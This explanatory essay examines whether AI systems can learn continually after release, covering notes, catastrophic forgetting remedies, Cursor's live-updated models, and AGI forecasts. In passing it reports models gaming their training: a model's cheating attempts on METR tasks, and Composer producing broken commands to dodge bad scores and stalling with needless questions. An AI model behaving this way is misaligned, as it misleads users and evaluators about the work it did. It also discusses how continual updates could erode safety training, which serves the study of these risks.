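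The store held fewer than 4,000 tokens, under half its limit, and condensing it regularly didn't remove the loss, so a bigger store would not have helped here. This result counts against the idea that an assistant will keep getting better as long as it keeps writing things down. A defender of notes could reasonably reply that a stronger model would write and use them better, since the essay's prediction depends on models improving.

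### What METR's time horizons add

AI systems can now do much longer tasks than before, even though their weights don't change during use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times human experts on software tasks and fits a curve to how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at around 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3.

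Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the number literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours. The Decoder, a news site, notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long and that METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

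The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain these numbers had become by the middle of 2026. In June, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Equal multiples of time also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

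Even so, a task that takes an expert many hours usually requires some learning along the way. METR's typical example is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the agent has to know what it has already tried. At the office assistant's rate, 16 hours of work would produce 320,000 tokens, which fits easily in a context window of one million tokens. So METR's time horizons are good evidence that frozen weights are enough for a day or two of programming.

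Time horizons are much weaker evidence about months of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that its human experts are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. If a newcomer needs two hours for something, a colleague who has worked on the same code for a year might need 20 minutes, but METR would still call it a two-hour task. The measure isn't meant to capture what the colleague learned during that year. METR also says that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems would not be a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. Likewise, an agent could finish a two-day task every other day for a year and be no better at the last than at the first.

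Figures from real workplaces are lower. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives these figures and includes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

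Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of messy, real research tasks that AI can do, and OpenAI's figures support him. One possible reason for the difference is that AI lacks accumulated experience. But real tasks also have vaguer goals, and people may judge the results more strictly than an automatic test does, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from a lack of learning.

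METR has since changed its tasks, and its November update includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This was a failure of judgement. People often develop judgement through experience, but the test doesn't show whether practice would have helped the models.

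### How to tell a skill from a fact

The clinic could test whether an AI assistant can learn to spot urgent cases as the human receptionist does. The assistant would sort messages by urgency for eight weeks, and each evening a vet would tell it which animals had turned out to be seriously ill.

The clinic would then compare it with a copy with its memory reset. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends this comparison and three kinds of question: the same cases again, new cases of the same type, and a different task with the same underlying structure. The percentages below are invented to show what to look for.

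| Correct decisions | Old messages | New messages, familiar species | New messages, unfamiliar species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset copy | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Experienced copy that only recalls facts | 98% | 72% | 60% |
| Experienced copy that has gained a skill | 98% | 88% | 72% |

Only the new messages can separate the last two rows, because a system can answer the old ones by looking up what happened. A third copy would make the test stricter. It would start fresh but receive a plain list of every past case and its outcome, without the advice the experienced copy had written for itself. If it did just as well, the records would explain the improvement, and the eight weeks of practice would have added nothing. All three copies should have the same amount of context and computing time, since more of either can raise a score by itself.

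The clinic should also repeat the test a month later, after the assistant has taken notes on many other things, to check that it can still do its old work. If the assistant passed with frozen weights, it would have gained a lasting skill by any reasonable standard, and Hendrycks and colleagues would have to explain why they still considered this a contortion. If it kept failing on new messages even with good notes, Patel would have much better evidence for his view than the saxophone example.

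The best system tested by Asawa and colleagues improved most clearly at predicting sales and at mapping which radio channels were in use, and gained very little at poker or at forecasting disease outbreaks. These results are mixed evidence that the system was better at collecting facts than at gaining skill. Mapping radio channels is largely a matter of keeping a list, while poker takes judgement about an opponent, which fits that explanation. But the system also gained very little when working in an unfamiliar codebase, where a list of what is where should have helped a lot.

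## Can a model's weights keep learning?

The alternative to keeping notes is to keep training the model after release, so that experience changes its weights. Companies could do this with their existing models, but training a network on something new tends to damage what it has already learned. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it is just as inevitable in large language models.

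### Forgetting with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*. It does task A perfectly when *w* = 1 and task B perfectly when *w* = 3, and its error is the squared distance from the best value, so (*w* − 1)² for A and (*w* − 3)² for B. Training on A sets *w* to 1. The developers then train the model on B alone, and each step moves *w* halfway to 3. As *w* goes to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, A's error rises from 0 to 1, 2.25 and about 3.1, and it approaches 4 as training continues. Each step is calculated from B's error alone, so nothing in the training keeps A's error from rising.

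The developers could add a penalty for leaving *w* = 1. Training then minimises (*w* − 3)² + *λ*(*w* − 1)², where *λ* is the strength of the penalty, and settles at

*w* = (3 + *λ*)/(1 + *λ*)

With *λ* = 1, *w* is 2 and the model has an error of 1 on each task. With *λ* = 3, *w* is 1.5, which cuts A's error to 0.25 but raises B's to 2.25. No choice of penalty can remove both errors, because A needs *w* to be 1 and B needs it to be 3.

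A large network can do better because it has spare weights. If the model has another weight, *v*, which starts at 0 and which only task B uses, B's error becomes (*w* + *v* − 3)². Now *w* = 1 and *v* = 2 gives zero error on both tasks. But ordinary training on B raises both weights equally, because each reduces B's error by the same amount, and it stops at *w* = 2 and *v* = 1, where A's error is 1. With any penalty for moving *w*, training ends at *w* = 1 and *v* = 2 instead.

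Spare capacity therefore makes it possible to learn without forgetting, but only if the training method uses it. Most remedies try to make training change *v* and leave *w* alone. This is much harder in a real network, because nobody labels the weights and most of them contribute a little to everything the network does. It also isn't clear that size alone helps. The *‘continual learning’ directory*, a bibliography, lists a 2021 paper called *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, but Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

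### Rehearsal, penalties and add-ons

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that training has to keep the error on A low too. HRL's driving system used it in DARPA's programme. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) call replay popular and effective but inefficient, because a model that keeps learning has to rehearse a growing amount of old material. Language models also go through several rounds of training with different purposes, and developers would have to replay examples from all of them.

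Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, is a version of the penalty. It gives each weight its own protection:

penalty = (*λ*/2) × sum of *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *w*ᵢ* is the value of a weight after training on the old task, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the model's old answers would change if that weight changed slightly. In the example, *F* would be large for *w* and zero for *v*. The method doesn't need the old data, but if every weight matters to some old task, it must again compromise between the old tasks and the new one.

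Developers can also leave the old weights unchanged and train only a LoRA adapter. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes. Lin and colleagues cite research finding that LoRA forgets less than full training but learns less.

Methods like these may already save money in narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of machine data from Bosch. The factory had introduced 25 product configurations over that time, and a model predicting maintenance needs had to learn each new one while still working for those in production. Keeping all the sensor data and retraining from scratch is often infeasible in such factories. Continual learning, combined with a method for making decisions under uncertainty,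 cut cost-related measures by over 40% compared with the alternatives, which included a separate model for each configuration. However, the study used past data, and predicting maintenance is a single task in 25 variations, whereas an office assistant would have to learn tasks that have much less in common.

### Changing only a few hundred memory slots

Lin and colleagues wanted to find which weights they could safely change to teach a model a new fact. They built a version of a 1.3-billion-weight language model in which one layer was a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the layer reads only a tiny fraction of the slots.

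Updating every slot that a new fact touched still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some of those slots also do general work such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore borrowed a formula from search engines, which use it to find the words that make a document distinctive:

score = (share of this batch's lookups that go to the slot) × log[(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)]

*N* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, which was 1,000, and *n* is how many of those batches used the slot. A grammar slot might get 2% of the lookups but appear in all 1,000 batches, so its score is 0.02 × log(1001/1001), or zero. A slot that gets only 0.4% of the lookups but appears in just nine of those batches scores 0.004 × log(1001/10), or about 0.018. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

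They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a separate set of general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with the sparse method. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with the sparse method as with the other two.

That is a huge improvement, but 11% is still a lot to lose after learning 1,000 facts. If every further thousand lowered the score by the same proportion, the model would keep less than a third of its original score after 10,000. The losses may not add up like this, and the researchers found that smaller training steps protected old knowledge better. But a system that learned every day at work would pass 10,000 facts fairly soon. Learning trivia is also very different from learning the kind of judgement the clinic's receptionist uses.

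The original method needed a model built with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. In the paper's tests, training all the weights taught the model little and made it much worse at school maths problems.

### Using a model as its own teacher

Language models already learn well within a session. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a way to move some of that learning into the weights. Their method uses the same model in two roles. The "teacher" has a question and an expert's answer in its context window, while the "student" has only the question. The student writes its own answer. At each token of that answer, the software compares the two roles' probabilities for every possible next token and adjusts the student's weights to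 bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

In the veterinary clinic, the teacher would have the vet's correction about dental prices in its context window, and the student would not. At the point where a reply could name a price, the student might give a 70% probability to a dollar figure and the teacher only 5%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this gap, is 0.7 log(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.95), or about 1.5. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The student then replies as if the correction were in its context window. Patel finds this kind of method promising.

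Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy someone else's words, which can change unrelated habits. In self-distillation, the model practises on its own answers and learns to match a teacher, which is the same model given a hint, such as an expert's answer. In one test, the model trained the ordinary way diverged from the original by 1.26 units, compared with 0.68 for the teacher. The hint also improved accuracy. The model chose the right software tool for 42% of requests by itself and 100% when it could see the expert's answer, and its reasoning was sound in the 50 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

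They then trained one model with 7 billion weights on three skills in turn: science questions, choosing software tools and clinical reasoning. The model kept all three skills with self-distillation, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill faded as soon as training moved to the next.

They also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. Some of the questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

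| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen weights, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation was nearly as accurate as a frozen model that could read the right article. The comparison overstates how well retrieval works, because the researchers always supplied the right article and a real search sometimes misses it. But it also shows that for facts somebody has written down, changing the weights gains little accuracy over looking them up.

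A Georgia Tech method called Synapse has a similar weakness. According to Inc. Russia, it updates a model using news articles and questions that another model has written about invented events, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. It raised one model's accuracy to 79%, compared with 54% for a rival method, and helped most with questions that link several events. But updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and ordinary search did better on those. It may be better to store connections and skills in the weights and numbers in a database.

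Self-distillation depends on how well a model learns in context, so it works better with larger models. On the science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. If the trend continues, it should work very well on the largest models, but they are many times bigger than any in the experiment. Self-distillation also needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long.

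Shenfeld and colleagues admit that the model still loses some old abilities. It also picked up odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text, because the teacher had one. The method needs good examples from experts, and they leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. Patel's video editor rarely gets a perfect example to copy and instead gets remarks like "this bit drags".

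Other researchers quickly took up the idea. *iSDFT* (2026) is one variant, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers theory, and *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) separates how much a model gains from how much it keeps. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) is more cautious. It says these methods "have claimed" near-seamless continual learning, and discusses ways they can fail. Learning three skills in a row is good evidence that the method reduces forgetting, but the test is far too short to show that a model could keep learning this way for years.

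### Weights that change at different speeds

In all these methods, someone decides when to train. Google researchers have tried building the learning into the model itself. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning may be closer than most people assume, and describes two of their designs.

Titans adds a small memory network to a language model. As the model reads, the memory network predicts one piece of information from another. When a prediction is far off, the software takes a small training step on the memory network alone. Older memories gradually decay. The rest of the model, which developers train beforehand to make good use of the memory, stays frozen.

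Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues published in November 2025, extends this to a chain of blocks that update at different rates. A fast block might change its weights after every short stretch of text, and a slow one only after a long stretch. New information enters the fast blocks first, and some of it gradually reaches the slow ones, which preserve older knowledge. The design resembles the brain's fast-learning hippocampus and slow-learning cortex, which the L2M teams had also copied.

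The most interesting test used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, after the researchers had replaced some of its frozen layers with such blocks. The model had to learn to translate two languages with few written sources, first Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model learning in context lost most of its ability in the first language after learning the second. The model with blocks that updated at three different speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. Translation is much closer to a skill than trivia is, but this test again covered only two tasks.

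Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the training data. It is also hard to tell which part of a model caused an error when several parts learn at once. Behrouz himself said that his results might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that".

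Changing the weights separately for each user would also be expensive. A company can serve many users cheaply because its chips load each weight once and use it for a whole batch of requests, and separate weights would break up those batches. They would also take more storage. A private copy of a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so a million users would need 16 petabytes. By comparison, 10,000 tokens of notes take up about 40 kilobytes. A company could discard the changes after each session, but the result would be more like a very long context window than a lasting memory. The essay predicts that the first customers will be businesses that pay to maintain one shared model trained on their own code and documents. That seems likely, because the storage would cost little compared with an engineer's salary of $200,000 a year.

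### When a network stops learning

A network that never forgot could still fail at lifelong learning if it lost the ability to learn anything new, a problem researchers call "loss of plasticity". One cause involves a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes the neuron's input below zero for every example, small changes to its weights no longer affect its output. Training then stops adjusting those weights, and the neuron keeps outputting zero.

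Loss of plasticity can also bring forgetting back. If the spare weight *v* stopped responding to training, the model could learn task B only by changing *w*, which would ruin its performance on task A.

Khurram Javed gave a human example of plasticity on Sequoia Capital's podcast. Some people lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are, and at first they can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, although their brains had always relied on that sense.

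Rich Sutton explains the loss by saying that a network starts with random weights, which give it varied features to build on, and that training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation, an algorithm that Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, trains a network in the normal way but keeps adding new neurons with random weights. Ordinary training then shows which are useful.

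This technique addresses loss of plasticity. When Sutton called forgetting "totally curable", he began with a different one, which gives each weight its own step size and has the system learn those sizes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would barely change the weights that hold old knowledge. This works very well in the two-weight example. If *w* takes steps a hundredth the size of *v*'s, learning task B moves *w* by only about 0.02, and task A's error is about 0.0004.

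Sutton and Javed haven't yet shown this in a large model. Sutton said that combining the two techniques "really well" would produce a far better kind of continual learning, which they hope to build at their company, Oak Lab, in the next couple of years. It is step two of a twelve-step research plan from 2022. Javed doesn't think anyone could add these algorithms to an existing language model, because the step sizes have to develop along with the weights. Someone would need to train a new model from scratch and accept worse results at first. He thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to do that.

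"Curable" describes a sensible research plan, but the evidence so far shows only that researchers can greatly reduce forgetting. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, from October 2026, still calls forgetting "a practical issue" in language models.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes programming tools, already updates the weights of models that people are using. The company says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocomplete model, Cursor Tab, and collect the data for the next training step.

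Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job. For each update, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns them into scores, and calculates how to adjust all the weights. It can release a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, programmers kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

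These gains are modest, but this is a real product whose weights keep changing with use. It still needs far more feedback than a new employee, who can improve from one manager's comments rather than billions of tokens. Javed points out that Cursor pools data from many users because updating a whole model on one person's example would damage its earlier knowledge. He wants to teach his own copy something specific, and says he doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the shared model learns.

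Composer also learned habits its makers didn't want. It sometimes produced broken commands, because that let it avoid a bad score. It also put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. Programmers would notice these habits fairly quickly, but an AI that learned from what pleased its users could pick up subtler ones.

### Did anyone solve it in 2026?

To judge Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, we need to say what would count as solved. Liu's standard is that a system should collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in the new information without overwriting the old. That covers how the system learns. A company buying an AI worker would want more:

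- It gains skills as well as facts, from the ordinary feedback that a colleague would give.
- It keeps its old abilities through thousands of updates, and can still learn afterwards.
- It works in a model as capable as the best ones on sale, at a price the company would pay.

None of the published methods meets this standard.

| Method | Model size in the main test | What the model learned in sequence | What happened to old abilities |
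|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts | 11% drop on general questions |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion | 3 skills | Kept all three, with some wider loss |
| Nested Learning | 8 billion | 2 languages | Nearly kept the first |

For comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, according to Transformer. Composer does better on practical use, since paying customers rely on it, but it learns from many people.

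In November 2026 a system came closer to running its own learning. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights received a copy of its weights, some marked maths problems and a place to write code, and edited the weights directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but in five of the eight reported sessions with this setup, the model withdrew its edit. This wasn't lifelong learning, because each session started again from the original weights and the gains never built up. The researchers tested only maths, and nobody appears to have repeated the result.

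Douglas could reply that he said "satisfying", not "complete", and that people should judge an AI by what it can do for them. The gu-log blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* says he made the prediction on the podcast *No Priors*, and that Anthropic's goal for the year was a "virtual co-worker" that would be in a company's Slack channels and join its meetings. Something like part of that co-worker now exists. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from the second half of 2026, mentions Claude Tag, an agent that serves a whole team in Slack.

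But the same essay describes continual learning as "entirely explicit" at present, meaning that agents still rely on stored notes. It says Claude's memory system often brings up irrelevant details, such as a user's job search in an answer about fruit flies. It treats a worker whose weights update every night as part of an "endgame vision". Someone like Greg Brockman, who thinks where memories end up is a detail, might still be satisfied, but most people who called continual learning the great missing piece would not be.

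By late November 2026, Douglas's prediction looked wrong on any strict reading, though one could argue for it on a generous one. Anthropic or another company may have a better unpublished method, but that wouldn't support his prediction much unless it appeared in something people could use.

Dario Amodei's remark that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems" has held up somewhat better. Self-distillation, a simple method that needs only one model and a short prompt, caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, though it took more computation. Andrej Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. Several promising papers have appeared since 2025, but it is too early to say whether any of them is one of those big papers.

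### Testing a model that keeps changing

The AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she gave in 2025 and updated in 2026, that continual learning would make AI systems much harder to evaluate and align. Many existing techniques are designed for a single model that doesn't change. Developers train a model to behave well, run safety tests and then release it. If its weights change with use, the test results no longer describe the model people are using.

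Alignment training is also stored in the weights, so a model can forget it like anything else. Suppose the clinic's assistant has learned to refuse to tell owners how much of a human painkiller to give a cat. Months of updates that reward helpful answers could undo that refusal without anyone intending it. Some users would undo such training on purpose. Transformer notes that malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if it updated after every piece of feedback. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, said at Davos in January 2026 that "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

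Cursor's schedule of a new version every five hours works out to about 34 a week. If outside evaluators needed two weeks to test one version properly, the company could release 67 more in that time. If every customer had a private copy, there would be as many models to test as customers.

Continual learning can still be managed. A company can run automatic tests on each version before release and go back to an earlier one if something goes wrong. It could also freeze most of the weights and let only a small part change, as Titans does. That would limit the damage, but probably the learning too. The researchers whose model edited itself want a person to approve every new version, which would be possible for 34 versions a week but not for a million private copies.

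Chan looks for starting points in research on catastrophic forgetting and in the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of knowledge as a web, where changing one belief can affect many others. The research on forgetting is encouraging because a method that protects old skills might protect good behaviour too. But developers would have to specify what it should protect. Lin and colleagues chose which slots to leave alone by running ordinary text through the model, and such text contains few requests that a model ought to refuse.

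Notes pose a milder version of the same problem, since a bad note can also change how a frozen model behaves. But people can read a file of notes and delete the line that caused the trouble. Nobody can yet do that reliably with billions of weights, which gives companies a reason to keep them frozen even if researchers solve the problem of forgetting.

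## What the forecasts say and how earlier ones fared

Forecasts of general AI are usually much harder to check than Douglas's prediction about continual learning. On the last day in Prague, speakers guessed dates for human-level AI for fun. Those guesses are an extreme case, and the report carried by the World Economic Forum advises taking them with "an entire shaker of salt".

| Speaker | Answer in August 2018 | Year |
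|---|---|---|
| Pavel Kordik, Czech Technical University | "five years or later" | 2023 or later |
| Ben Goertzel | 8 December 2026 | 2026 |
| Marek Rosa | Ten years | 2028 |
| Ryota Kanai, head of the company Araya | 2030 | 2030 |
| John Langford | Maybe 20 years | 2038 |
| Tomas Mikolov | 50 years | 2068 |
| Kenneth Stanley, Uber AI Labs | Between 20 and 2,000 years | 2038 to 4018 |

Goertzel jokingly predicted that general AI would arrive on his 60th birthday, promising to delay it until then so that he could have a great party. As of late November 2026, his date is the next to arrive. Only Kordik's has passed, and his forecast can hardly be wrong, because "or later" covers every year since 2023. The other forecasts give dates in 2028 or later. Goertzel's more serious forecast of "less than ten years" also runs out in 2028.

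People will still disagree on 9 December about whether Goertzel was right, because he gave a date for human-level AI but no test for it. Human-level AI arrived before Goertzel's birthday by the standard of Chen and colleagues, but it is still years away by Patel's much higher standard. Kordik did acknowledge that human-level AI was very hard to define.

### What the newest forecasts ask

Recent forecasts define AGI more carefully. In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and members of the public answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under its definition, an AGI system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical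 tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

This doesn't mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. The date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the even-odds date is around 2057. (This is only rough, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.)

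The panelists were also predicting each other's opinions. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will take five years to admit it, should answer 2045. Such questions are easy to misread. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this kind.

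The institute's definition doesn't explicitly require learning. But a professional at the 90th percentile has usually spent years getting to know the job, so if Patel is right about office work, a system that couldn't learn on the job wouldn't meet the definition. A model with frozen weights could still meet it if good notes can replace that learning.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, uses lists of tests instead. In July 2026, its median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting question that copies the criteria for the "general" system, one unified system has to meet them all. One criterion is a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and judges are told to ask difficult questions.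 The "weakly general" question also requires a unified system, and its tests include the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A bettor cites both requirements as reasons for doubt in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*.

None of these tests requires a system to keep learning after its release. A two-hour conversation can show whether a system learns during the conversation, but not whether it remembers anything the next day. Developers can also train a system on an Atari game in advance. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the same concern, that a "rigid model" that can't develop new abilities for itself might still count. A handful of bettors put the chance of a yes at 76%.

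In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says it could come later if a lack of continual learning or memory holds AI back "in a way that hackish scratchpads can't compensate for".

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, forecasts dates for milestones on the way to general AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that these dates had moved only slightly earlier by August. One milestone, the "Automated Coder", is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

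*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But these figures don't show that either company has an Automated Coder, because both may still need skilled people for the work that AI can't do.

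*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the group also uses a harder milestone: AI that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. This is the only definition here that explicitly includes learning, though it doesn't specify how long the skills have to last.

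| Forecast | What has to exist | Even odds by | Must it learn after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system that passes a list of tests | September 2027 | No |
| Metaculus, "general" | One system that passes harder tests | November 2030 | No |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Perhaps, if the jobs require it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than top professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Perhaps, if the jobs require it |

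### Two dates for almost the same thing

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

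The survey asks about two milestones, which AI Impacts defines. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Manifold's *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance* lists the earlier dates for full automation.

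| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of office software when they read "every task", and of priests and nannies when they read "every occupation".

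The survey's definition of full automation requires only that people could build the machines, but Sarma and colleagues say it also requires economic deployment. In one passage they also describe the survey's other milestone as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human, a much easier standard that they elsewhere trace to Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review and people checked it, so its definitions are worth comparing with the originals.

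The wording of a survey question can change the forecast even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The combined forecast also depends on how researchers merge the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they must fit a curve to the few points each person gives, then merge the curves, and that both steps take judgement. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance by 2032 and 90% by 2040, while another gives 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2090. The average of their 50% dates is 2061. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50% chance by 2040, because (90% + 10%)/2 = 50%.

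A headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" therefore depends heavily on choices few readers will notice. The change from one survey to the next is more informative than any single date, provided AI Impacts keeps the questions and methods the same.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Some smaller predictions already have results, though nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about METR's time horizon, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That increase, reported less than three weeks after the survey opened, was 84% of what the median expert expected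 over eight months.

The median expert also gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. At METR's older and slower rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take about 17 months, until September 2027. The experts were in effect predicting that doublings would slow to about one every two years. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but so far their forecast for this benchmark looks too cautious, and the public's more so.

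Longer forecasts have mostly moved in the same direction. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years. Respondents in 2024 expected it in 18 years, although only eight years had passed. This shows that researchers now consider the older answers too pessimistic, but the new ones could still be wrong.

The date given by Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model also moved earlier. She estimated how much computing the human brain does and projected when developers could afford that much, which gave a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that progress then outpaced her assumptions, and that versions with newer data point to around 2030. They add that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the result by decades, so an error of 20 years in either direction may be weak evidence about the method.

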